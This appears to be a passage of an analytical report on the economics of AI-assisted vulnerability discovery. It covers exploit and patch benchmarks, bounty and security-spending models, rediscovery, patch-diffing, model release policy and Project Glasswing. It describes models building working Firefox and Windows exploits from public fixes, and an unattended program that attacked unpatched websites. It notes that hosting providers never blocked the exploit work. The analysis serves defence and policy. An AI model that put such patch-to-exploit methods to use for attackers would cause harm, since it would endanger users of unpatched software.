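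GPT-5.5 had the best exploit score, 0.44, meaning it took 44% of the original thief's profit in the average case. It also had the best patch rate in Huang and colleagues' summary, 23.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 21.3%. But an older model, apparently GPT-5.2, has a patch rate of 24.5% in one of their tables and 17.5% in another. Only the first figure matches a whole number of the 94 patch cases (23), so the older model may have done best.

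We can't conclude from these scores that patching a flaw is twice as hard as exploiting it. The agents attempted 200 exploits and 94 patches, so the two scores don't cover the same set of flaws. The scoring rules also differed. An exploit that took half of the money earned half a point, but a patch that failed on one ordinary transaction earned nothing. However, the agents had more help with patches, which makes the patch scores look worse. For both tasks they knew the type of flaw and the function that contained it, but for patches they could also study the original attack step by step.

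Model charges were about equally low for attack and repair. GPT-5.5 cost $2.39 per exploit case and $2.31 per patch case. It succeeded in 22 of 94 patch cases, so each passing patch cost about $10. GPT-5.2 cost 50 cents per case, or about $2 per passing patch if the higher success rate is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $21.86 per case and produced only one passing patch, at a total cost of about $2,000.

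None of these prices includes a person's time. A patch that passes the test is only known to keep a sample of past transactions working, and an owner with millions of dollars in a contract would want somebody to review it. Cloudflare's head of security warns that companies that rush out a fix without time to test it end up with worse bugs than the ones they fixed. A patch would also be useless for the many contracts that nobody can change after launch.

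Huang and colleagues describe EVMbench, another test of finding, exploiting and repairing flaws in smart contracts. It uses 117 bugs from competitions in which reviewers look for flaws in a project's code. The agents get the source code and run their exploits on an empty local blockchain. This resembles an owner checking a contract before launch, when it is easy to fix. The contracts don't hold real balances, so EVMbench can measure how often a model succeeds at attack and repair, but not what either is worth.

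### How much an owner should spend

The break-even value tells an owner whether a search is worthwhile, but not how much to spend in total. The standard model for that question comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. A company would lose an amount L in a breach, which has probability p₀ if the company spends nothing on security. Spending z lowers the probability to p(z). The company chooses z to maximize

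(p₀ − p(z)) × L − z

A company should keep spending on security until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar makes a breach less likely, but by less than the dollar before. For two broad families of functions p(z), which give the probability of a breach after spending z dollars, they prove that the company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without any security. If a company with no security has a 20% chance of losing $1 million, it expects to lose $200,000, so it should spend at most about $74,000.

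The best amount to spend is usually well below the limit. Suppose that spending $10,000 halves the 20% risk, spending $20,000 cuts it to a third of its original level, and so on, so that p(z) = 20% / (1 + z/$10,000). The company should then spend about $34,700. The table shows how AI could change this.

| Effect of AI | Best spending | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | $34,700 | 4.5% |
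| Each dollar of defence achieves twice as much | $26,600 | 3.2% |
| A breach is twice as likely without defence | $53,200 | 6.3% |
| Both | $39,700 | 4.5% |

In the last row, the company is as safe as before but pays $5,000 more. Equal improvements in attack and defence can therefore leave defenders worse off even when they respond perfectly.

The 37% limit depends on the functions used in the model, and Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other plausible functions lead to higher spending. The model also assumes a single period, a company that cares only about its average result, and attackers who don't react to its defences. For software that other people rely on, the most important assumption is that L includes only the company's own losses. If 90% of the damage from a flaw falls on users, a company that follows the model will ignore that 90%. Under the model, a maintainer who loses nothing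 from a flaw should spend nothing on fixing it, even though the fix may be worth millions to others.

### How large a bounty should be

A company that relies on bounty hunters also has to choose the reward. For a race between n ethical hackers and m malicious ones, Gal-Or and colleagues calculate the bounty for a severe flaw that maximizes the company's profit:

bounty = ½ × [L + (kₕ/kₐ) × W − r] − ½ × (m + n)(m + n − 1)/m × kₕ/K

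Here L is the company's loss from an attack, W is the attacker's expected gain, r is the value of the reputation an ethical hacker earns by finding the flaw, and K is the chance that the software still has a severe flaw when it goes on sale. The costs of search effort are kₕ for ethical hackers and kₐ for attackers. The bounty rises with the company's loss and the attacker's gain. It falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of reputational value, so public credit can replace some of the cash.

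To see what happens when AI lowers the cost of searching, suppose L is $1 million, W is $200,000, r is $20,000 and K is 50%. Each side has five hackers, and the effort cost is $30,000 for both. These values are only illustrative but satisfy the model's conditions.

| Change in search costs | Best bounty | Share of the attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 25% |
| 20% lower for attackers only | $75,000 | 38% |
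| 20% lower for ethical hackers only | $138,000 | 69% |
| 20% lower for both | $158,000 | 79% |

In this formula, the bounty rises when AI makes flaws cheaper to find, whether the cost falls for attackers, for ethical hackers, or equally for both. If attackers search more, the company has to pay more to compete with them. If ethical hackers can search more cheaply, each dollar of bounty buys more searching, so a larger bounty is a better investment. A bounty fraction fixed at 10% would therefore be a poor assumption for a market in which AI is changing the cost of search.

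The formula leaves out the cost of checking invalid reports, although Gal-Or and colleagues discuss it as a practical problem. A company that pays $200 to check each report spends about $1,300 per valid report if 15% are valid, as was once the case for cURL, and $4,000 if 5% are. A larger bounty could attract more invalid reports as well as more valid ones. Gal-Or and colleagues find that a company running a private programme, in which it chooses who may take part, should invite fewer ethical hackers than the number of attackers it expects.

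Another response is to pay for better reports. Pesoli and colleagues expect companies to offer less for a suspected flaw and more for a report with a reliable test, a list of affected versions and a usable fix. They cite Google, which paid more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, and changed its Android and Chrome rewards in April 2026 to reflect what AI can do.

Bounties may also matter less than the model assumes. Happe and colleagues report that cURL received no fewer reports after it stopped paying for them. The credit for finding a flaw in such a well-known program may be enough, or some searchers may have other reasons. No break-even value based on the bounty, including the $60,000 figure, applies to people who search for free.

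## Whether searching for flaws uses them up

A break-even value applies to one search at one date. If defenders then fix nine tenths of the flaws, the incidence rate falls to a tenth, and the next attacker needs ten times as many scans to find each flaw. With Gervais and Zhou's numbers, an attacker with no rival would break even at $30,000 instead of $3,000. Defenders who search a lot could therefore make later attacks unprofitable if the supply of flaws is limited and attackers tend to find the same ones as defenders. Researchers have argued about both conditions for more than twenty years.

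### Rescorla's doubt

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether finding and reporting flaws does enough good to make up for this. He divided the damage from a flaw into two parts:

- Cpriv is the damage before the flaw becomes public, when only the attackers who found it and a few associates can use it.
- Cpub is the damage afterwards, when any attacker can.

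A flaw that a well-meaning researcher reports causes damage of Cpub. A flaw that the researcher keeps quiet about causes no damage unless somebody else finds it, which happens with probability p. If that person is an attacker, the damage is Cpriv + Cpub. Reporting therefore lowers the expected damage only if

p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

Suppose a flaw would cause $250,000 of damage before it became public and $1 million after. Reporting it is worthwhile only if there is more than an 80% chance that somebody else would have found it. If the damage before publication were $9 million, the threshold would be 10%. Rescorla assumed that everybody who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker, which favours reporting.

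He couldn't observe p directly, but it can't be higher than the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. To estimate the total number of flaws, he fitted a standard software reliability model to the dates of past reports. The model's rate of discovery at time t is N × b × e^(−bt), where N is the initial number of flaws and b is how quickly people find them. If reports become rarer over time, we can estimate how many flaws are left. If the rate stays constant, the supply is effectively endless, and two people will almost never find the same flaw.

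Rescorla concluded that his data couldn't rule out a constant rate of flaw discovery. He found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. He did find one for Red Hat 6.2, but other factors could explain it. Freedom to Tinker's *An Inexhaustible Supply of Bugs* (2004) raised minor quibbles with his main argument but said the data analysis alone made the paper worth reading.

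In Rescorla's model, every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. He admits that this assumption weakens the case for reporting flaws, because if people found them in a fixed order, the next searcher would soon find any flaw the last one had not reported. Thor Lancelot Simon raised this objection on a mailing list, writing that in his experience other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that nobody had studied the question enough.

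### Old code and new code

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested Rescorla's claim on OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They collected 140 flaws from seven and a half years of reports, then searched old versions of the source code to find when each flaw first appeared. This let them separate flaws in the original 1998 version from those that developers added later. Each row of the table gives their counts for flaws that the developers fixed over a period of about two and a half years.

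| Versions | Fixed flaws from the original version | Fixed flaws from later code |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.7 | 39 | 12 |
| 2.8 to 3.2 | 33 | 23 |
| 3.3 to 3.7 | 15 | 18 |

Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that reports of the original flaws were becoming rarer. The decline was slow, with the median flaw surviving for at least 2.6 years. Meanwhile, new code kept adding flaws, which account for more than half of the fixes in the last row.

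They couldn't measure how hard people were searching. If researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD, reports would have fallen even with as many flaws as before. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, but today's developers don't necessarily write safer code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a study of flaw lifetimes that danakj (2024) quoted to a Chromium mailing list, likewise found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws over time.

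Rescorla's doubt is therefore much weaker for a fixed body of old code than for a product that keeps changing. Suppose new code adds ten flaws a month, and each month defenders fix a constant share of all the flaws present. The number left after each month's fixes eventually settles at 10 × (1 − share) / share.

| Share that defenders fix each month | Flaws left after the fixes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
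| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | about 1 |

Defenders who fix 90% of the flaws each month keep the program almost free of them, but they can never stop searching. If developers added code twice as fast and still made the same number of mistakes per line, each number in the right-hand column would double.

### When two searches find the same flaw

Each flaw that defenders remove hurts an attacker only if the attacker would have found it too. Suppose a program has a fixed pool of flaws, an attacker's search would find a share a of them, and defenders find and fix a share d first. If the two searches are independent, the attacker keeps

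a × (1 − d)

If a pool contains 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 50% of them has 50. If defenders have fixed 90% of the pool, they will have removed, on average, 45 of those 50, leaving the attacker with five. If defenders have fixed only 5%, the attacker still has an average of 47.5, so the defenders' work makes hardly any difference.

The result changes if the searches aren't independent. In this example, the defenders find 90 flaws and miss ten, while the attacker finds 50. If both sides find the easiest flaws first, the defenders find all 50 of the attacker's flaws, and the attacker has none left. If the attacker's method happens to find all ten flaws that the defenders miss, the attacker has ten left. Defenders would therefore want to search the same way attackers do, which is a reason to give them whichever models attackers are likely to use.

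Flaws that defenders have found but not fixed don't count towards d, so a project with no time for repairs gains little protection from a better search.

Studies differ widely on how often a second person independently finds a known flaw, which is called rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study for the research institute RAND looked at zero-days that their finders had kept secret. According to Flashpoint, these flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. The study estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a secret collection within a year. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 reported flaws and found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Earlier studies had found rates of 1% to 9%.

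If we use 12.7% for d, the attacker keeps about 87% of its flaws. But a rediscovery rate also depends on how many people are looking and how similar their methods are. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which used rediscovery to estimate how hard flaws are to find, concluded that finding and patching flaws in Chromium and Firefox clearly makes things harder for attackers.

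AI probably raises the rate of rediscovery. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how a security analyst, Himanshu Anand, reported a flaw that let anyone get goods from an online shop for free. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member who sorts such reports told him that when somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports follow within days. This is one anecdote, and the flaw may have been easy to find. But if rediscovery does become this common, Rescorla's formula favours reporting much more often than it did in 2004.

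### Why the last flaws are the most expensive

Böhme and Falk's 2020 study of fuzzing found that doubling the number of machines lets a fuzzer find the same flaws in half the time. But finding linearly more flaws in the same time requires exponentially more machines, so each new flaw takes more additional machines to find than the last.

This happens when some flaws are far harder to trigger than others. Imagine a program with ten flaws that a fuzzer triggers about once in 1,000 attempts, ten that it triggers once in 10,000, ten once in 100,000, and so on. The search then produces roughly these results:

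| Attempts | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 |

Suppose an attacker can afford 10,000 attempts at finding flaws in a program and a defender can afford a million. The attacker finds 20 flaws, and the defender, who spends 100 times as much, finds only 40. Those 40 include nearly all of the attacker's 20, so once the defender has fixed them, the attacker has almost none left to exploit. To find ten flaws that the defender missed, the attacker would need about ten million attempts, ten times the defender's budget. A defender who outspends an attacker can therefore be quite safe even if the program still has many flaws.

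This protection depends on both sides using the same tool. If a new tool can trigger a flaw in 1,000 attempts that took the old one ten million, an attacker with the new tool can easily find flaws that the defender's million attempts missed. The defender then has to search the program again with the new tool, and has an advantage only if it gets the tool first.

### Does AI search run out of flaws?

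The results of running an AI model repeatedly look somewhat like a fuzzer's, although a model needn't behave like one, because it reads code and forms a theory about what might be wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes a test in which Claude models tried to trigger 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine using the published fixes. Mythos Preview triggered 14, the first after 12 minutes and the last after about three hours. In a reliability test with 50 runs per flaw, it succeeded every time on seven.

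For those seven, the other 49 runs added nothing. More runs help only with flaws that the model finds some of the time. Changing the model made a larger difference. Opus 4.5 triggered two of the flaws, and Opus 4.8 triggered 11. But all the models had the flaws' rough locations, so we can't tell from this how quickly an unguided search runs out of new flaws.

Firefox provides some evidence about unguided searches, because several models have searched its code in turn. After 271 flaws from Mythos Preview and many others had been found, OpenAI researchers used a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 more that nobody had known about. Mozilla rated all 81 as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in announcing a high number, but Mozilla has released fixes for many of the flaws, and one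 of its engineers confirmed that searches by several generations of models had missed them.

So the earlier models hadn't come close to finding all the serious flaws in Firefox. They may have found most of those they could find, though, as we would expect if a new model works like a new tool. Neither company published how much each search cost, so we can't say whether the cost of finding the next flaw is rising.

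Counts of published flaws don't show whether searching is using up the supply. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* reports that 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Far more searching is going on, so the count would rise even if the supply were shrinking quickly. Ozment and Schechter had the reverse problem with OpenBSD.

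The number of flaws reported as fixed also depends on how a company counts them. Firefox 159, released in October 2026, fixed 167 flaws, 41 of them reported by OpenAI, according to KultureGeek's *Firefox 159 est disponible pour corriger 167 failles de sécurité*. Mozilla used to publish one entry for a group of memory errors found by its own staff, but now publishes one for each error. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to publish the flaws they find themselves.

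### Attack first, defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose work Commey mentions, argue that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high. The formula for a shared pool gives a simple version of this. If both sides find the same share x, the attacker keeps x × (1 − x).

| Share that each side finds | Share the attacker keeps |
|---|---|
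| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

At first, better tools help the attacker, because the defender finds too few flaws to interfere much. Once both sides find more than 50% of the flaws, each further improvement takes more usable flaws away from the attacker than it adds. A model that raises both sides from 10% to 50% is therefore dangerous, while a more capable model that raises them from 50% to 99% makes defenders safer. Under a release threshold based on capability alone, the second model would count as the greater risk.

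The turn in favour of defence depends on several conditions, and changing any of them can delay or prevent it:

- Defenders have to search about as well as attackers. If they find only half as large a share, the attacker keeps x × (1 − x/2), which rises all the way to 50%.
- They have to fix each flaw and get the fix to users before an attacker uses it.
- The two searches have to overlap. If attackers and defenders found entirely different flaws, the attacker would lose nothing however much defenders spent.
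- New code must not add flaws faster than defenders can remove them.
- The pool has to become small enough to matter. Rescorla cites an argument by Anderson that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours attackers, who need only one while defenders have to find them all.

Anderson's point makes the last row of the table less comforting. If a program starts with 100 flaws and each side independently finds 99% of them, the attacker will have about one flaw on average that the defender missed, and there is a 63% chance of at least one. Defenders of a program like Firefox have better odds because an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws.

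Many of these conditions depend on how a developer releases a model. Giving defenders access first can raise d before a rises. A wider release to both sides at once can move both values through the dangerous part of the table. Nobody has measured where in the table a given program is.

### How a fix can lower the attacker's cost

The formula a × (1 − d) assumes that fixing a flaw immediately stops the attacker from using it. In practice, the fix can help the attacker find the flaw during the patch gap.

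A fix lowers the cost of finding a flaw by narrowing the attacker's search to files that are more likely to contain one. Suppose it costs $1 to search one file, and one file in 1,000 contains a useful flaw. Finding a flaw then costs $1,000. If the next update changes 20 files and two of the changes repair such flaws, searching only those files cuts the cost to $10 per flaw. The attacker still has to build the exploit, but avoids most of the fruitless searching. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that Google gives much the same explanation for attackers' interest in patched flaws. Attackers may need even less information than a fix provides. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own agents could find an unpatched flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about.

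Building an exploit from a fix used to require a specialist and a lot of time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from Firefox fixes in about 12 hours. It finished the first within an hour of the fix appearing, 18 days before users received that fix in Firefox 148. The model also triggered 18 of 21 patched flaws in the core of Windows without access to the source code, for about $2,200, or $122 each. Keeping source code secret therefore gives only limited protection.

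### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Anthropic's best results came from a model it didn't offer to the public. In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could do something similar with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. The test, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), was meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources.

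Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. For each release, the researchers gave the model that version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the release date, and told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model then worked without help, deciding which changes were relevant to security and choosing the flaws to use. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

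The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 at the providers' prices. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. None of the companies that hosted the model blocked the work or refused a request. Ament and colleagues had described the work as a security exercise, but nothing else distinguished it from a real attack.

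The $1,000 is the cost of one more exploit after the preparation is complete. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least $16,700 for each of six versions. An attacker could spread such costs over more releases, or avoid some of them by copying somebody else's setup. If 10,000 people visited the page, the attacker would need to earn 10 cents from each to cover $1,000, or $1.67 to cover $16,700.

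The six successes are also less independent than they look. KIberblick reports that the model found the same unpublished flaw in every attempt. It needed this second flaw to break into the most recent versions of Firefox, because a published fix alone didn't get the model past the browser's other protections to the file. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, and Ament and colleagues expect this to make similar attacks harder. They didn't show that GLM 5.3 could find another such flaw for a further $1,000.

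The second flaw also illustrates rediscovery. The model found it every time, so another attacker with the same model would probably have found it too, and Mozilla broke every attack that relied on it with a single fix. In Rescorla's terms, p was close to 1 for anyone using GLM 5.3 on those versions, so the case for reporting the flaw was very strong. The same experiment also shows the harm that worried him, because the other half of each attack came from fixes that were already public.

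Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to get GLM 5.3 to carry out a comparable attack on Chrome, without success. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. A smaller version of GLM 5.3 produced a chain of Chrome exploits in the Anthropic test mentioned earlier, but with a researcher's help. Ament and colleagues also make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

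### Shortening the gap

An exploit based on a public fix loses most of its value when users update. With six releases in 40 days, each version was current for a little under seven days on average. If the next version contains the fix, an attacker who needs 12 hours to build the exploit can use it for about six days, and one who needs 48 hours can use it for less than five. If Mozilla could ship every fix within 12 hours, an attacker as fast as GLM 5.3 would gain very little from the exploit.

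The delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users matters more when defenders find more flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 in April 2026. If each fix had been public for a week before users received it, about 100 of those flaws would have been open to this kind of attack on an average day. With a delay of one day, there would have been about 14. Most of them wouldn't be enough for an attack by themselves, but a defender who finds flaws faster without releasing fixes faster still gives attackers more flaws to use.

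Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers also keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla will similarly try to publish fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times, so that an attacker who learns about one flaw from a fix has to find the next without such help. Mozilla already holds back some of the tests that come with a fix, since a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

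Browsers are an easy case for defenders because they update themselves. Epoch AI is more worried about phones and home routers, whose owners often wait weeks or months for a fix. Websites can be slow to update too, and attackers have started to automate the work of turning fixes into attacks. In November 2026, Google reported that it had found a program on an exposed server that ran continuously, compared popular website software before and after each security fix, wrote an attack and used it on sites that hadn't updated. No human approved the individual attacks. The server also contained data stolen from victims.

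## Whom a restricted release delays

The fourth premise of the cost argument is that releasing a model gives attackers something they would otherwise lack, and that withholding it harms defenders less than it harms attackers. A low attack cost doesn't establish either claim. Attackers may already have another model that is nearly as good, and defenders without access may take longer than attackers to find a substitute.

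### What a release adds

A model can make attacks very cheap and still have close to zero counterfactual uplift, meaning that its release adds almost nothing to the options users already have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports costs for tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 4.6 because it made attacks too cheap, an attacker with similar tasks could have switched to GLM-5.2 and paid about $9 less for each.

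Break-even values allow the same comparison. Suppose an attacker using a new model breaks even on targets worth $6,000. If the break-even value with the best model already available is $7,000, withholding the new model protects only targets worth between $6,000 and $7,000. In the earlier example of 1,000 contracts, the smallest of which held $10,000, withholding it would protect none. If the break-even value with the best available model is instead $60,000, withholding the new one would protect 900 of the contracts. The new model's break-even value is $6,000 in both cases, so a developer can't tell which case applies without also testing the alternative.

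Two models' prices can be compared only on tasks that both can do. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading US models turned 20 of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into full exploits in July 2026, and GLM-5.2 turned none. An attacker who needs one of those 20 exploits and can't write it by hand would gain the whole exploit from access to a leading model. A model can therefore help a great deal with a few difficult attacks even if it adds nothing to most.

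### Commey's model

Uplift also depends on the user. Commey divides users into three groups. Well-resourced attackers can steal a withheld model, copy it or find another. Ordinary defenders, such as small companies and open-source maintainers, usually have fewer ways to get a substitute. Opportunistic attackers have little money or skill and become active mainly when a model is easy to get.

If the developer restricts the model, well-resourced attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate λS and defenders at a rate λD. The rates for separate routes add up. For example, an attacker with yearly rates of 0.2 for theft, 0.25 for buying access through a middleman and 0.5 for a rival developer's release has a total rate of 0.95 a year, so the average wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years.

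Commey gives early access more weight than late access by discounting the future at a rate ρ, which he sets at 0.35 a year. A group that gets the model immediately has 1/ρ, or 2.86, discounted years of access. A group that first has to find a substitute has λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)]. The difference is what restriction costs the group:

lost access = 1/(λ + ρ)

At the baseline rates of 0.95 for attackers (λS) and 0.70 for defenders (λD), attackers lose 0.77 discounted years and defenders lose 0.95. The loss shrinks as λ rises, so restriction gives attackers an access advantage exactly when λS is greater than λD.

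The next table uses the same rates to show what an immediate release would add one year later, if the model is equally useful to everybody.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year | Chance that only release would provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers, with a rate near zero | about 0% | about 100% |

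Release adds the most for opportunistic attackers, less for defenders, and the least for well-resourced attackers. The order of the first two rows also depends on the rates. In one of Commey's counterexamples, where λS is 0.2 and λD is 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders.

Commey assumes the baseline rates to illustrate the model rather than estimating them, and he lists the time each group needs to find a substitute among six quantities that are still unmeasured. He also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which is doubtful if the main route is a new open-weight model that both can download on the same day. The access advantage would then depend on who can put the model to use first. The developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips), which a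 state agency can buy much more easily than a small hospital can.

### Why faster attackers don't settle the question

An access advantage for attackers doesn't prove that release is better. To compare the policies, Commey adds the other benefits and losses. In his simplest version, α is the harm done by a unit of capability in attackers' hands, and β is the harm prevented by a unit in defenders' hands. The table applies this version to his illustrative values, with α and β both set to 1. It compares releasing the weights, with default safeguards, to keeping the model under controlled access. A positive number means release is better.

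| Effect of release | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Stronger defence | +0.61 |
| Privacy, competition and other benefits of wide access | +0.26 |
| Earlier access for well-resourced attackers | −0.30 |
| More misuse by opportunistic attackers | −0.21 |
| Losses that nobody can reverse once copies are public | −0.13 |
| Total | +0.23 |

Release is better here, but fairly small changes to the values reverse the result. Controlled access is better if α/β rises above about 1.8 with β still at 1, if opportunistic misuse does slightly more than twice as much harm, or if the irreversible losses are 2.7 times as large. Each of these could easily be true, since the values were only illustrative.

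Slower attackers can also reverse this result. With the values in the table, release does less harm than restriction until well-resourced attackers need about 2.6 years on average to find a substitute. Defenders need 1.43 years, so release can be the better policy even when attackers are slower than defenders. Comparing λS with λD shows whom a restriction delays more, but not which policy does less harm.

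Commey's full version also assumes that large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate harm. At the baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second. He advises against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the optimum lies close to the two-year maximum he imposed. Across the 2,048 combinations of inputs he tried, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, defender-first access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities. When he narrowed or widened the input ranges, the share for controlled access varied from 7.7% to 32.3%.

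The model gives a clearer result for a state that already has an equivalent AI system. Restricting release then does not change the state's capability but takes a tool away from defenders, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm. A developer who cites a hostile state to justify withholding an AI system would first have to show that the state lacks a substitute.

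### The chance that a head start works

Defender-first access creates a head start only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Let μ (the Greek letter mu) be the rate at which selected defenders deploy, and τ (tau) the length of the window in years. The probability density of deployment at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying these and adding up over the window gives

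chance of success = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The defenders' chance of success is the product of two factors. The first is the chance that they would finish before attackers if there were no time limit, and the second is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window. With μ = 2 (an average deployment time of six months), λS = 0.95 and a six-month window, the factors are 67.8% and 77.1%, so the chance of success is about 52%.

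| Change to this example | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Attackers take twice as long to find a substitute | 57% |
| The window lasts a year | 64% |
| The window never ends | 68% |
| Defenders deploy twice as fast | 74% |

Doubling the speed of deployment helps defenders more than any extension of the window. A developer sets the window but can influence deployment only indirectly, for instance by paying for patches and tests. If attackers are fast and defenders slow, a long window is nearly useless. In Commey's example, with λS at 4 and μ at 0.5, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time.

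The formula describes one typical deployment. If the selected defenders look after half of the software that attackers would target, the other half gets no head start. The formula also leaves out ineffective fixes and the possibility that a selected defender lets the model leak. If deployment includes getting the fix onto users' machines, μ depends on the patch gap, so a company that finds flaws in a day may still have a low μ.

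### What happened under Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried defender-first access on a large scale in 2026. Under Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, had access by 7 April, some several weeks earlier. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organizations followed in June.

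In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used public records to measure the effect. He collected all 176,384 flaws that received an identifier in the international catalogue between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 that appeared only in a Chinese database. He matched the flaws to the companies whose products they affected, and used two lists of known attacks to identify which flaws attackers had exploited and when.

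Mosk's main comparison is between 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models before the launch, so none of them could join later. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. If disclosures tripled at the Glasswing firms and rose by half at the Chinese firms, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling. This estimate is valid only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Mythos Preview. Mosk found no clear divergence between the groups in the months before access, and no effect when he tested an imaginary launch a year earlier.

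Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. The increase also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The number of flaws the firms credited to their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month.

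The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.92 percentage points, about two thirds of the original 1.4%, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number exploited, which Mosk compared with the number at 26 large non-Chinese firms, did not change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

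The share of disclosed flaws that are exploited can fall even if attacks don't. If disclosures rise by 120% and the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the share drops by 55%. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution and describes the result as suggestive. Attackers weren't using the new flaws, at least not yet. Fixing them may prevent later attacks, but attackers probably developed many of the exploits they used during the study before it began. The numbers are also too small to detect a moderate change in attacks, although they rule out a doubling.

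### What the Glasswing study can and can't show

The estimate of 120% depends a good deal on the comparison group. The increase was only about 40% relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, with weaker statistical support. That comparison stops in May because some of these firms may have gained access in June, so it misses the months with the largest increases. The lower estimate could plausibly reflect either the shorter period or the different firms. Oracle, which is in the comparison group, went from 28 disclosures per month before the launch to 719 after the June expansion, and the public record doesn't show whether it had access by then.

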